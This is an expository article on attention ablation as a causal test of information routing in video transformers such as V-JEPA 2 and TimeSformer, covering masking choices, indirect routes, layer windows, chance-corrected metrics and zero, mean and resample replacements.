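# Attention ablation as a causal test of where information is routed in video transformers

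## How video transformers pass information between frames

A video transformer is a neural network that cuts a clip into small blocks, turns each block into a vector, and updates all the vectors together through a stack of layers. Much of the information that distinguishes a video from a set of still images, such as which way an object moves or which of two events came first, isn't contained in any single block, so the network has to combine information from different moments. It does this through attention. In an attention ablation, researchers remove chosen parts of the attention while the network runs, without changing its trained weights, and check whether the network still represents something it represented before, such as the direction in which a ball rolls.

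### From clip to tokens

V-JEPA 2, a video encoder from Meta, is a useful example because two of the main ablation studies use it. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained it on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and having the network predict an internal representation of the hidden parts, rather than their pixels. The encoder divides each clip into blocks that span two consecutive frames and 16 × 16 pixels. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, ran it on 16-frame clips at 224 × 224 pixels. Each pair of frames gives a 14 × 14 grid of 196 blocks, so the eight pairs give 1,568. A learned linear map turns the pixel values of each block into one vector, called a video token, which holds 1,024 numbers in the Large version of the model.

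The word "tubelet" has two meanings. Assran and colleagues use it for a single block, whereas Joseph and colleagues measure distance in time in tubelets, so that one tubelet is a whole time step of 196 tokens. The second meaning is more convenient when the aim is to cut connections between time steps. Each token covers two frames, so it can capture a little motion before any attention takes place, because a small shift between the frames changes the block's pixels in a way that a linear map can pick up. Larger motion, such as a ball crossing half the picture over 16 frames, is spread across many tokens, and the model needs attention to combine them.

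### Attention, heads and the residual stream

Every token has a running vector, called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to that vector instead of overwriting it. In its course notes, the Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, traces this idea to a post by the AI company Anthropic.

Attention happens in heads, parallel units that each have their own weights. For a token $i$ with current vector $x_i$, a head computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$, after a normalisation step on each token separately. It then forms

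$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

where $d$ is the length of the query vector. The match between the query of token $i$ and the key of token $j$ gives a score; the softmax (the fraction on the left) turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one; and the output $o_i$ is the weighted average of the values. The rest of the layer, as Bertasius, Wang and Torresani (2021), in *Is Space-Time Attention All You Need for Video Understanding?*, write it out for video, comes to

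$$x_i' = x_i + \sum_h W_O^{h}\, o_i^{h}, \qquad x_i'' = x_i' + \mathrm{MLP}(x_i')$$

with $h$ running over the heads and the MLP being a small feed-forward network, again with a normalisation step before it. Because the heads enter as a sum, a researcher can delete one head's term and leave the others standing.

Attention is the operation to ablate because its sum over $j$ is the only step in which one token's vector enters another token's update. The residual addition, the normalisation and the MLP act on each token separately. If every weight $\alpha_{ij}$ with $j \neq i$ were zero in every layer, each final token would depend on no part of the clip except its own block of pixels.

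The MLPs still matter. Attention may copy a ball's earlier position to the token that covers its current position, and an MLP may then compute the ball's direction from the two positions. In that case, ablating the attention would remove the direction even though no attention head computed it. Attention ablation therefore tests how information moves between tokens, and the computation that uses this information may happen elsewhere.

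An attention connection is one pair of tokens $(i, j)$ in one head of one layer. The Large version of V-JEPA 2 has 24 layers with 16 heads each, or 384 heads in all (Yang, Liu and Nie, 2026, *Beyond Head Importance*). Each head has 1,568², or about 2.5 million, connections, and seven-eighths of these link different tubelets. Information can also travel indirectly, from token A to token B in one layer and from B to C in a later one, so cutting the connection from A to C may change nothing.

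Removing attention from V-JEPA 2 removes some of the model's information about position in space and time, along with the content. This is because Assran and colleagues use a rotary position embedding, which rotates parts of the queries and keys inside attention by angles that depend on the token's time step, row and column. Bertasius and colleagues instead add a position vector to each token at the input, so it stays in the residual stream even when heads are ablated.

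### Which tokens can read from which

V-JEPA 2 uses joint space-time attention, in which every token can attend to every other token in every layer, both forward and backward in time. The encoder of *VideoMAE* (2022), which learns by reconstructing the pixels of hidden blocks, works the same way. A token in the upper right at the end of the clip can attend directly to one in the lower left at the start. This complicates ablation, because any of some 1,500 other tokens can still relay information between two tokens after the direct connection is removed.

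One version of TimeSformer, the model of Bertasius and colleagues, separates attention over time from attention over space. Within each layer, a token first attends to the tokens at the same position in the other frames, and then, with new queries, keys and values computed from separate weights, to the tokens in its own frame. With 8 frames of 196 patches, this takes 206 comparisons per token, against 1,569 for joint attention. No single connection links a moving ball's old position to its new one, so the information has to go forward in time at the old position and then across the frame, or across the frame first and forward in time in the next layer. A researcher can switch off all the time attention and leave the space attention intact, but information can still pass between frames through the classification token, an extra vector that gathers information from the patches for the final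 prediction. Every patch can attend to this token in both the time step and the space step.

Bertasius and colleagues also trained a version with space attention only. On Kinetics-400, a dataset of labelled human actions, it reached 76.9% accuracy, against 77.4% for joint attention. On Something-Something V2, where the order of events matters far more, it reached 36.6% against 58.5%. This comparison is not an ablation, because the space-only networks were trained without attention between frames rather than losing it after training. But it shows why the choice of task matters. A network can do nearly as well on Kinetics-400 without attention between frames, so an experiment that cuts this attention could show little effect for that reason alone.

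The remaining design hands the video to a language model. As Gou, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on How Video-LLMs Answer Video Questions*, describe it, an image encoder processes each frame separately, a projection layer maps the resulting tokens into the vector space of the language model, and the text of the question follows after the last frame. The language model adds a causal mask $M$ to the attention scores before the softmax:

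$$M_{ij} = 0 \ \text{ if } j \le i, \qquad M_{ij} = -\infty \ \text{ if } j > i$$

Since $\exp(-\infty) = 0$, masked positions get zero attention weight, and each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Information therefore passes only from earlier frames to later ones. The question comes after the video, so its tokens can attend to every frame, but video tokens cannot attend to the question. *Map the Flow* (Kim, Kim and Han, 2025), for example, uses 8 frames of 144 tokens each, so 1,152 video tokens precede the first word of the question.

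A language model that receives video tokens from an encoder can compare two frames in at least two places. A token from the later frame can attend to the earlier frame, or a question token can attend to both. Cutting attention between frames blocks only the first route. Encoding each frame separately helps the experimenter because no token contains information from another frame when it enters the language model. This advantage disappears when the encoder is itself a video model, as when Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2 to a language model, because that encoder has already mixed information between frames.

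### What a probe shows

Researchers usually test whether a network represents direction by training a probe, a small classifier or regressor that predicts a variable from the frozen network's internal vectors. Joseph and colleagues generated 392 clips of a single rolling ball, with eight directions, seven speeds and seven starting positions. They averaged the tokens in each layer of V-JEPA 2 and fitted a linear probe to the average. Speed could be decoded from the early layers onwards, but direction could be decoded reliably only from about a third of the way through the network.

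When Joseph and colleagues probed single patches instead of the average, they found traces of direction in earlier layers too, but these were so scattered that no single patch held enough to decode direction. Between layers 7 and 8 of the Large model, individual patches began to hold enough. The jump at that depth therefore marks a change in where direction is available and in what form, but it does not establish that attention assembles direction there. Attention could have spread the information across patches, or an MLP could have converted information that was already there into linear form.

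The probe can also combine some of the information from different frames itself. Averaging over tokens mixes all eight tubelets outside the network, and a probe on the average can pick up a variable that no single token contains. Attentive probes can do more of this combining because they have their own attention. Assran and colleagues evaluate V-JEPA 2 with attentive probes four layers deep.

How much a probe finds depends heavily on the task and the set-up. In *What, Where, and How*, Musa, Forghani and colleagues probed V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2. Their probes read camera motion well, scoring above 90 where chance is 50, but stayed near chance on intuitive physics. Joseph and colleagues, using linear probes on V-JEPA 2, told physically possible clips from impossible ones with roughly 85 to 95% accuracy. The difference presumably comes from the clips and the probes. Even a perfect score would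 not show whether the network uses the variable, since a probe can read information that no later layer uses.

### Why attention maps do not settle it

The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ describe how much each token reads from each other token, but they don't reliably show how much information moves between them. Each weight multiplies a value vector, so even a weight of 0.9 transfers almost nothing if that vector is close to zero or $W_O$ maps it to nearly zero. Information that does reach a token may have no effect on later computation, and a map of one layer's weights omits routes through other layers.

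Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, recount how language model researchers learned that attention maps alone don't show what a model relies on. In 2019, Jain and Wallace showed that attention patterns very different from the learned ones could yield the same predictions, and Serrano and Smith found that removing the tokens with the highest attention weights often made little difference. Wiegreffe and Pinter then distinguished plausible explanations, which look right to a person, from faithful ones, which match what the model does. Only intervention can test faithfulness. Attention maps are still useful for choosing what to intervene on. For example, Joseph and colleagues measured how far each head reaches in space and time before deciding which connections to cut.

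### Where the test comes from

Head ablation began as a way to find out how many of its heads a trained language model needs. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads at test time by setting their terms in the sum to zero. In an English-to-French translation model, removing a single encoder head changed translation quality significantly for only 8 of the 96 heads, and for half of those 8 the quality improved. When many heads were removed together, performance fell sharply after the translation model had lost about 20% of its heads and the language model BERT about 40%. A head may seem dispensable only because another head can replace it, and removing heads one at a time cannot reveal this.

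In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) gave each head a learnable gate and penalised open gates, so training determined which heads to remove. This removed 38 of 48 encoder heads from an English-to-Russian model and lowered its BLEU, a translation score out of 100, by 0.15. The last heads to be removed attended to neighbouring words or followed grammatical relations. The encoder kept training while its gates closed, so the surviving heads could take over work from the removed ones. (Voita and colleagues froze the decoder so that functions would not migrate there.) The result therefore shows how few heads a model can manage with after adjusting, but not what the original model relied on.

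In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva and colleagues (2023) studied how a language model recalls a fact about a named subject. They moved from ablating attention heads to attention knockout, which blocks attention between chosen word positions in chosen layers. Knockout sets the attention scores for those connections to minus infinity, as the causal mask does for later positions, and the softmax then distributes the weight among the remaining connections. Geva and colleagues noted, as the method's main weakness, that information may have passed between the two positions before the first blocked layer.

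Geva and colleagues also concluded that MLPs contributed most to enriching the subject's representation. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in models based on Qwen, a family of language models from Alibaba, early attention layers contribute more than the MLPs to recall at the subject's last token. Findings about where information flows evidently need rechecking in each new architecture, and video models differ more from the models Geva and colleagues studied than Qwen does. Kim and colleagues have since applied knockout to video-language models, as have Gou and colleagues. Yang and colleagues ablate whole heads in four video encoders, and Joseph and colleagues cut the connections between nearby tokens in V-JEPA 2.

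## Choosing which connections to cut, in which layers, and what to measure

To test the claim that V-JEPA 2 computes the direction of motion through attention between neighbouring frames, a researcher has to decide which frames count as neighbours, in which layers the computation happens, where to look for direction after cutting the attention, and what result would count against the claim.

Attention in V-JEPA 2 can't separate the two frames inside a tubelet, so "neighbouring frames" has to mean tubelets whose time steps differ by exactly one. Direction becomes readable about a third of the way through the network, so the cuts should be made in the layers up to that point. A cut in layer 15 of 24 would test something else, such as whether later attention maintains the direction. If the claim is right, cutting the connections between neighbouring tubelets in the early layers should lower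 the score of a direction probe placed just after the cut. It should also lower the score more than a control ablation of comparable size that removes connections that don't matter under the claim.

A good control for cutting attention between adjacent tubelets is to cut the same number of connections between distant ones. Eight tubelets give 64 pairs of query tubelet and key tubelet, of which 14 (22%) are adjacent and another 14 are four or five steps apart. If the near cut destroys direction information and the far cut doesn't, the result supports the claim that attention between neighbouring tubelets matters in particular. If both cuts do equal damage, the experiment supports only the weaker claim that attention across time matters.

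### What each kind of cut tests

Removing a whole head tests whether its output matters, regardless of what information it carried. In V-JEPA 2, a head attends across space and time at once, so removing it stops both its spatial and temporal transfer. Yang and colleagues therefore measure each head's reach in space and in time separately, since a head can attend to nearby frames but across the whole picture. They then rank the heads by reach or by importance and remove them in sets.

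*Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026), a study of spatial reasoning in vision-language models, also removes growing sets of heads, ranked by how strongly each one mediates the answer. Removing the lowest-scoring heads as a control did much less damage. But removing the heads that mattered for locating objects also hurt judgements about spatial relations, even though the two tasks' important heads overlapped little. So a drop on one task doesn't show that the removed heads serve only that task.

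Cutting all connections between two groups of tokens, in every head of the chosen layers, tests whether one group needs to attend directly to the other in those layers. Kim and colleagues use this kind of cut to block the question's tokens from attending to the video's. It identifies the tokens involved but not which heads carry the information between them. For the claim about direction, the groups are the tubelets.

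Joseph and colleagues instead cut by distance. With $(x, y)$ for a token's column and row in the grid of patches and $t$ for its tubelet, they define

$$d_s(i,j) = \sqrt{(x_i-x_j)^2 + (y_i-y_j)^2}, \qquad d_t(i,j) = |t_i - t_j|$$

and remove every connection whose distance is at or below a threshold, in space, in time or in both. This suits a claim about local processing in general, but these thresholds start from zero. A temporal threshold of 1 removes the adjacent tubelets and also the token's own tubelet, including its connection to itself. A spatial threshold, as defined, applies at every time step, so it also stops a patch from attending to the same position earlier or later in the clip. Neither mask isolates neighbouring frames, which would take a mask with $d_t = 1$ exactly.

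The broadest design cuts one type of connection in every layer. Gou and colleagues do this in video-language models for three types of connection: temporal (between frames), spatial (within a frame) and language-to-video. This tests whether a model can do without that type, but doesn't show which layers use it. Removing temporal attention from every layer reduced performance only slightly. The models may instead compare frames at the question's tokens, or the benchmark questions may seldom require a comparison.

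### Indirect routes

Suppose frames 1, 2 and 3 have one token each and pass through two layers of attention. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume each token attends equally to all three, attention passes the vectors on unchanged, and there are no MLPs or normalisation. Each layer then adds the average of the three vectors to every token. Call frame 1's starting vector $a$. If no connections are cut, frame 3's final vector contains $a$ with a coefficient of exactly 1.

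If frame 3 is now blocked from attending to frame 1 in both layers, it divides its attention equally between frame 2 and itself. In the first layer, frame 2 still receives $a/3$ from frame 1. In the second, frame 3 receives half of that, $a/6$, from frame 2, although it never attended to frame 1.

| Cut | Amount of $a$ in frame 3 after two layers |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Frame 1 to frame 3, layer 1 only | 5/9 |
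| Frame 1 to frame 3, layer 2 only | 2/3 |
| Frame 1 to frame 3, both layers | 1/6 |
| Frame 1 to frame 3 in both layers, and frame 1 to frame 2 in layer 1 | 0 |

If there is little noise, a linear probe trained after the cut can learn weights six times larger and read $a$ from the remaining one-sixth of the signal as well as before. The probe score may therefore stay the same even though the cut removed most of the signal.

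The number of detours grows with depth. Counting "stay where you are" as a possible step, there are three routes from frame 1 to frame 3 through two layers, and one survives the cut. Through four layers there are 27, and 8 survive. To block every route, a researcher has to cut a set of connections that separates the source from the destination, such as all those from frame 1 to other frames. Cutting only the connections between neighbouring tubelets doesn't do this, because information can still go from tubelet 1 to tubelet 4 and then back to tubelet 2. If direction survives the adjacent cut, the claim may still describe what the intact model mainly does. The result would then reflect redundancy, meaning that the same information was available by more than one route.

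Video-language models have fewer indirect routes around a cut, because the causal mask stops information from passing through the question back to the video tokens. If a researcher cuts all attention between frames in every layer, only the text tokens can still combine information from different frames inside the language model.

Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (*What's in the Image?*, 2024) found an indirect route of this kind in InternVL2-76B, a large vision-language model. They asked it to describe photographs and blocked the words of the description from attending to the image in every layer. The model still named prominent objects, because the tokens of the request "describe the image" had already collected information from the image. A second language model compared the objects in the new description with those in the original one. The average F1 score, which combines the share of newly listed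 objects that were in the original description with the share of original objects that were listed again, was 0.4 over 80 images.

Blocking the request's tokens from attending to the image, while still letting the description's tokens attend to it, brought the score to zero. Kaduri and colleagues take this as proof that the request's tokens hold an essential summary of the image. This result is weaker evidence than the result of the first cut. In their examples the model declined to describe the image or kept repeating "I'm sorry", so the cut may have disrupted generation in general as well as removing information.

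### How many layers to cut

The second and third rows of the table above show why cutting a single layer often has little effect. When the cut is in layer 2, frame 3 already has some of frame 1's information in its residual stream from layer 1. When the cut is in layer 1, the information crosses in layer 2 instead. In a real network, information has many more chances to cross before or after the cut layer.

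*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* tested this in text models. In GPT-2, blocking the last word position of a prompt from attending to the words that state the relation (such as "is owned by") made no significant difference to the answer's probability when done in just one layer, but it did when done over a window of several layers. The main experiments used windows of 9 of GPT-2's 48 layers and 5 of the 28 layers in GPT-J, a second language model.

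Kim and colleagues report the same problem in video-language models. When they blocked too narrow a window of layers, information bypassed the cut through the residual connections. Wider windows lowered the answer's probability more reliably. They chose nine layers, following the earlier work on text, and compared windows of 1, 5, 9 and 13 layers in a sensitivity analysis. Blocking one layer produced only marginal drops, while the three wider windows produced substantial ones.

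So their result doesn't depend on using a nine-layer window. But nine layers are 19% of GPT-2's depth and 28% of the depth of their 32-layer main model, so copying the number made the window relatively wider. A five-layer window already gave clear drops and would have located the effect more precisely.

A nine-layer window centred on layer 10 covers layers 6 to 14. If only layer 10 matters, every window centred on a layer from 6 to 14 still includes it, so a plot of the drops shows a broad hump instead of a spike at one layer. Two separate stages of transfer less than nine layers apart can appear as one.

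A wider window also disrupts the model more generally. Geva and colleagues tried windows of up to 21 layers and found that the drop kept growing, which they expected because a model that loses more connections is less able to process its input properly. A larger drop can therefore mean that the cut has blocked more alternative routes, or only that it has disrupted more of the computation. To separate the two, the control ablation needs to cover the same layers as the main cut.

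Cumulative cuts are a useful alternative to a sliding window. Cutting from layer $l$ to the end tests whether the transfer is complete before $l$, and cutting from the first layer up to $l$ tests whether the remaining layers can still carry it out. Kim and colleagues ran both to check for leakage. A third variant cuts everywhere except in a chosen range, which tests whether that range is enough by itself. When Kaduri and colleagues left the image accessible only in layers 20 to 40, about a quarter of the network, the descriptions scored between 0.75 and 0.81, close to the intact model's scores.

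To test the claim about direction, a sensible plan is to cut the connections in every layer up to the point where direction normally appears, then shrink the range from either end until the effect goes away. The probe should sit directly after the last cut layer. If it sits at the end of the network, the uncut layers before it can rebuild direction from the positions that the tokens still encode.

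### Checks before running the experiment

Surviving connections should be counted for each query as well as in total, because a mask that removes a modest share overall may remove nearly all connections from some tokens and almost none from others. Published counts also need checking. For one 13-billion-parameter model, Kim and colleagues report that 14.3 million of 32.2 million connections survive and call this 37%, but the ratio is 44%.

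It also helps to check whether the remaining connections still form a route between tokens. One way is to write each layer's mask as a matrix of ones (connection kept) and zeros (connection cut), with ones on the diagonal because the residual stream always carries a token forward, and then multiply the matrices in layer order. A nonzero entry in the product for a pair of tokens means that information can still get from one to the other.

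The number of connections says little about how much attention goes through them. In the experiments of Kaduri and colleagues, the request's tokens made up less than 5% of all tokens and received over 60% of the attention. Before cutting, run the intact model and compute the weight that each query will lose,

$$\rho_i = \sum_{j \in C_i} \alpha_{ij}$$

where $C_i$ is the set of keys about to be cut for query $i$. Knockout redistributes the lost weight, so every surviving weight grows by a factor of $1/(1-\rho_i)$. Losing 22% of the attention multiplies the rest by about 1.3, and losing 90% multiplies it by 10. Two cuts with the same number of connections can therefore be very unequal interventions, and a good control should match the main cut on $\rho$ as well as on the count.

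This check also shows whether the cut includes a token with a special role. In GPT-2 and GPT-J, blocking attention to the first position in the prompt substantially lowers the answer's probability, whatever word is there. Geva and colleagues found a drop of up to 60% when they blocked attention to the subject of the sentence. When they repeated the experiment with the first position left open, the drop was up to 40%, so a third of the apparent effect came from a position with no particular connection to the subject.

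Finally, look for queries with no keys left. Number the tubelets from 1 to $T$ and remove every key within $t$ steps. A query in tubelet $i$ keeps some keys only if

$$\max(i-1,\; T-i) > t$$

With eight tubelets and $t = 4$, the queries in tubelets 4 and 5 lose all their keys, so this is a concern for the largest temporal thresholds that Joseph and colleagues used. When every score in a row is minus infinity, the softmax is zero divided by zero. Instead of running the intended experiment, the program may return an error value, an output of zero or, if it uses a large negative number in place of minus infinity, equal attention to all the keys that the researcher meant to remove.

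### What to measure

The same cut can appear to have a small or large effect depending on the measure. When Joseph and colleagues removed attention to all patches within nine grid steps, the $R^2$ of a direction probe on the average of all tokens fell from 0.97 to 0.92 (1 is perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than always guessing the mean). The $R^2$ of a probe on single patches fell from 0.72 to 0.14, and accuracy at telling possible from impossible events fell from 78.3% to 60.6%.

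These results don't conflict, because the averaging happens outside the network and combines fragments of information about direction that are scattered across patches. The single-patch score is therefore more relevant to a claim that attention builds this information. Showing that the model uses it requires measuring the model's output.

Accuracy is easy to understand and hard to compare across tasks, because guessing is worth more on some tasks than on others. Telling possible from impossible events is a choice between two, so 50% is worth nothing. The fall from 78.3% to 60.6% looks as if the model kept 77% of its performance. Measured from chance, it kept

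$$\frac{60.6 - 50}{78.3 - 50} \approx 37\%$$

Gou and colleagues report accuracy as a share of the intact model's accuracy, without correcting for chance. When LLaVA-Video's text tokens had no access to the video, the model kept 48% of its accuracy on EgoSchema, a test about first-person videos. Its normal accuracy is 58.4%, so it still answered about 28% of the questions correctly. Each question has five options, so guessing would give 20%. Measured above chance, the model kept about 21% of its performance. Gou and colleagues attribute the accuracy that remains without video to the language model's knowledge of the world, but guessing would produce a good part of it.

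Kim and colleagues first discard the questions that the intact model gets wrong, which puts baseline accuracy at 100% for every task. They then cut attention between frames in the first half of the layers. Their tasks have two or four options, so a model reduced to guessing would lose 50 points on some and 75 on others:

| Task | Options | Points lost | Loss if the model only guessed | Share of the possible loss |
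|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action antonym | 2 | 24.1 | 50 | 48% |
| Action sequence | 2 | 20.2 | 50 | 40% |
| Scene transition | 2 | 18.0 | 50 | 36% |
| Moving direction | 4 | 44.8 | 75 | 60% |
| Object count | 4 | 60.8 | 75 | 81% |

Object count loses 3.4 times as many points as scene transition. The correction lowers this ratio to about 2.3 but doesn't change the order of the tasks.

Keeping only the correct answers also keeps lucky guesses, although Kim and colleagues say it removes the noise of random guessing. A model that knows 40 of 100 answers on a two-option task and guesses the other 60 would get about 30 of those guesses right and score 70%. A cut that destroyed no relevant knowledge and only reshuffled the guesses would turn about 15 of the 30 lucky answers wrong. Accuracy on the 70 kept questions would then fall by about 21 points, roughly as much as on the two-option tasks in the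 table. Kim and colleagues do have evidence against this explanation, because the same cut in the second half of the layers lowered accuracy by less than two points on every task. Without such a control, a 20-point drop on a two-option task would be hard to interpret.

Most of their plots show the relative change in the probability of the model's original answer,

$$\frac{p_{\text{knockout}} - p_{\text{base}}}{p_{\text{base}}} \times 100$$

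The relative change in the answer's probability picks up effects too small to change the answer, so it is better than accuracy for comparing layers within one task. But its size doesn't show whether the answer changed. On a two-option question, a fall from 0.99 to 0.60 is a change of −39% and leaves the answer the same, while a fall from 0.55 to 0.45 is only −18% but changes the answer. The floor again depends on the number of options: a confident model reduced to guessing shows about −50% with two options and −75% with four. Geva and colleagues measured the same quantity over a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, where the floor is close to −100%, so their percentages are on a different scale from those of Kim and colleagues.

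When the intact model is nearly certain of an answer, a cut can remove most of the evidence for it and barely change its probability. The log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, make this loss visible. A fall in probability from 0.999 to 0.9 is a relative drop of only 10% but lowers the log-odds by 4.7, while a fall from 0.6 to 0.4 is a relative drop of 33% but lowers them by only 0.8. Log-odds are therefore worth reporting alongside probability whenever the tasks differ in how confident the intact model is. Kim and colleagues track only the first piece of the answer, so their measure also requires the competing options to differ in their first piece. Otherwise, the probability will stay high whichever option the model prefers.

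## Choosing what takes the place of the removed attention

Every attention layer adds a vector to the residual stream, so a researcher who removes a head or a set of connections must choose what replaces the missing contribution. The replacement may be zero, an average over many clips, the output from another clip, or whatever the remaining connections produce after the softmax redistributes the weight.

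The replacement affects what the experiment tests. Suppose a head adds nearly the same vector for every clip, plus a small part that depends on the ball's direction. Setting the head's output to zero removes both parts, so a drop in a direction probe's score may come mostly from losing the constant part. Replacing the output with its average across clips removes only the part that varies.

### Masking before or after the softmax

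Attention knockout sets the scores of the cut connections to minus infinity. Write $s_{ij}$ for the score between query $i$ and key $j$, $C$ for the set of cut keys, and $m$ for the share of the query's attention that went to them (the $\rho_i$ of the earlier check). Each remaining key gets the weight

$$\alpha'_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{n \notin C} \exp(s_{in})} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})/Z_i}{\sum_{n \notin C} \exp(s_{in})/Z_i} = \frac{\alpha_{ij}}{1-m}, \qquad Z_i = \sum_n \exp(s_{in})$$

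The middle step divides the numerator and denominator by $Z_i$, the original denominator of the softmax. Masking connections before the softmax therefore gives the same weights as computing the ordinary softmax, setting the cut weights to zero and dividing the others by their sum. Kim and colleagues use knockout, and Joseph and colleagues zero the weights and renormalise, so their experiments cut different connections but replace them in the same way.

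The alternative is to zero the cut weights and leave the others as they were, so that they sum to $1-m$:

$$\alpha'_{ij} = 0 \ \text{ if } j \in C, \qquad \alpha'_{ij} = \alpha_{ij} \ \text{ otherwise}$$

Suppose a query attends to four keys with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and their values are the single numbers 10, 2, 1 and 1. The intact output is 6 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 6.6. Removing the first key and renormalising changes the remaining weights to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the output to 1.5. Without renormalisation, the remaining weights stay at 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and the output is 0.6.

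To see where the difference comes from, write $\bar v_C$ for the attention-weighted average of the cut values and $\bar v_K$ for that of the kept values. The intact output is $m\,\bar v_C + (1-m)\,\bar v_K$, and the two methods change it by

$$\text{renormalised: } \; m(\bar v_K - \bar v_C), \qquad \text{not renormalised: } \; -m\,\bar v_C$$

Without renormalisation, the query loses exactly what the cut keys supplied, which is 6 in the example. Renormalisation also adds 0.9 from the kept keys.

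This gain can complicate a control ablation. Removing only the second key raises the first key's weight from 0.6 to 0.75 through renormalisation, and the output from 6.6 to 7.75. Similarly, cutting attention between distant tubelets as a control strengthens the attention between neighbouring ones. The control might leave direction intact partly because it has strengthened the connections the hypothesis is about.

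Zeroing without renormalisation avoids this, and its effects within a layer add up. Removing the first key has an effect of 6, removing the second has an effect of 0.4, and removing both has an effect of 6.4. One drawback is that attention normally passes any component shared by all the value vectors through unchanged, because the weights sum to one. If the remaining weights sum to 0.4, that component shrinks to 40% of its usual size.

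Second, some information about the cut tokens gets through. The kept weights are still divided by the original denominator $Z_i$, which includes the scores of the cut keys. Suppose the first key had matched the query less well and received a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.6, with the other three scores unchanged. Its value would still be blocked, but the output would be 1.2 instead of 0.6. A probe could use the size of the output to tell how well the query matched the cut token. With renormalisation, the output is 1.5 in both cases.

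Knockout is better for testing whether a token needs direct access to certain other tokens in a layer, because it blocks all information from the cut tokens through those connections. Information already in the token's residual stream remains, as does anything that other tokens relay. Zeroing without renormalisation is better for measuring how much the connections contributed to the intact model's output.

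### Why knockout distorts some heads more than others

The factor $1/(1-m)$ is 2.5 when the cut removes 60% of a query's attention and 20 when it removes 95%, so the same cut can affect two heads in the same layer very differently. If a researcher cuts attention to nearby tokens, a head that placed 20% of its attention there still produces mostly what it did before. In a head that placed 95% there, the tokens that previously supplied 5% of the output now supply all of it.

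The heads that concentrate most on the removed tokens are therefore the most distorted. In the experiment by Joseph and colleagues, these are the local heads they wanted to suppress, which have the largest $m$. If direction disappears after the cut, either the loss of local information or the amplified input from distant tokens may be responsible. The amplification factor alone doesn't determine the damage, since the output changes by $m(\bar v_K - \bar v_C)$, which is small when the kept and cut tokens have similar values.

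One check is to run the cut with and without renormalisation. If the probe's score falls equally in both versions, amplification is an unlikely cause, because only one of them amplifies anything. A further option is to fill the gap with the average of what the cut connections usually supply:

$$o'_i = \sum_{j \notin C} \alpha_{ij} v_j + \mathbb{E}_{X'}\Big[\sum_{j \in C} \alpha_{ij}(X')\, v_j(X')\Big]$$

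Here $X'$ runs over the clips of a dataset. If the first key's contribution in the example averages 5 over many clips, the output becomes 5.6. Using the mean keeps the output near its usual size without amplifying the other keys, although the kept weights still depend on the cut scores, which remain in the softmax denominator.

### Replacing a whole head's output

When the target is a whole head, the simplest replacement is zero:

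$$o_i^h \leftarrow 0 \quad \text{for every token } i$$

Zero ablation removes everything the head adds, including any part that is the same for every clip, which later layers may depend on.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?*, zeroed cross-attention heads in Wan2.1, a text-to-video diffusion model, while it generated a bouncing basketball. The prompt influences the video only through cross-attention. Zeroing a small set of heads that had a high estimated contribution and whose attention followed the ball's path made the path collapse. Zeroing a different set, which had a low estimated contribution and whose attention didn't follow the path, left the ball motionless. Zeroing only the heads in this second set that were outside the first two layers didn't change the ball's shape or path.

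Li and colleagues suggest that the earliest heads matter for starting the motion. Alternatively, later layers may depend on the part of those heads' output that is constant across prompts. Zero ablation can't distinguish between these explanations, but mean ablation could.

Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over a dataset of $N$ clips. With $P$ token positions per clip, the average can take two forms:

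$$\bar o^h = \frac{1}{NP}\sum_{x}\sum_{i} o_i^h(x) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \bar o_i^h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} o_i^h(x)$$

Yang and colleagues use the first form, computing one mean vector per head from the intact model, over all training videos and token positions, and inserting it at every position. This removes both the head's information about the clip and the way its output normally varies across space and time. In V-JEPA 2, where information about position enters through attention, a drop in performance may partly reflect the loss of this positional variation. The second form uses a separate mean for each position, so it removes only what varies between clips. It is better for testing claims about the content of the video.

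Both forms keep the average signal, which can include information about the variable under study. If 80% of the clips show a ball rolling to the right, the mean output leans towards "right", so the ablated head still biases the model towards "right" on every clip. Balancing the dataset over directions prevents this. Even then, the mean may be a vector that the head never produces. If the head's output moves around a circle as the direction changes, the mean over eight evenly spaced directions lies at the centre, not on the circle.

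Resample ablation avoids such unusual values by taking the head's output from a randomly chosen other clip $X'$:

$$o_i^h(X) \leftarrow o_i^h(X')$$

Each inserted vector is one that the head really produces, and the information about the present clip is gone. In its place comes information about another clip, which may contradict the other heads. A model that receives "left" from one head and "right" from another may do worse than one that receives nothing from the first. The replacement can also be right by chance, in about one draw in eight when there are eight equally common directions and in half of all draws when there are two. The result should therefore be an average over many draws. Resampling is useful for checking that an effect doesn't come from the artificial values that zero and mean ablation insert. (If the researcher instead picks a clip that differs only in direction, this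 becomes activation patching with a matched clip.)

How far each replacement moves the output depends on the head's mean $\mu$ and on its variance $\sigma^2$ across clips. The expected squared distance from the original output is

$$\text{zero: } \; \sigma^2 + \lVert\mu\rVert^2, \qquad \text{mean: } \; \sigma^2, \qquad \text{resample: } \; 2\sigma^2$$

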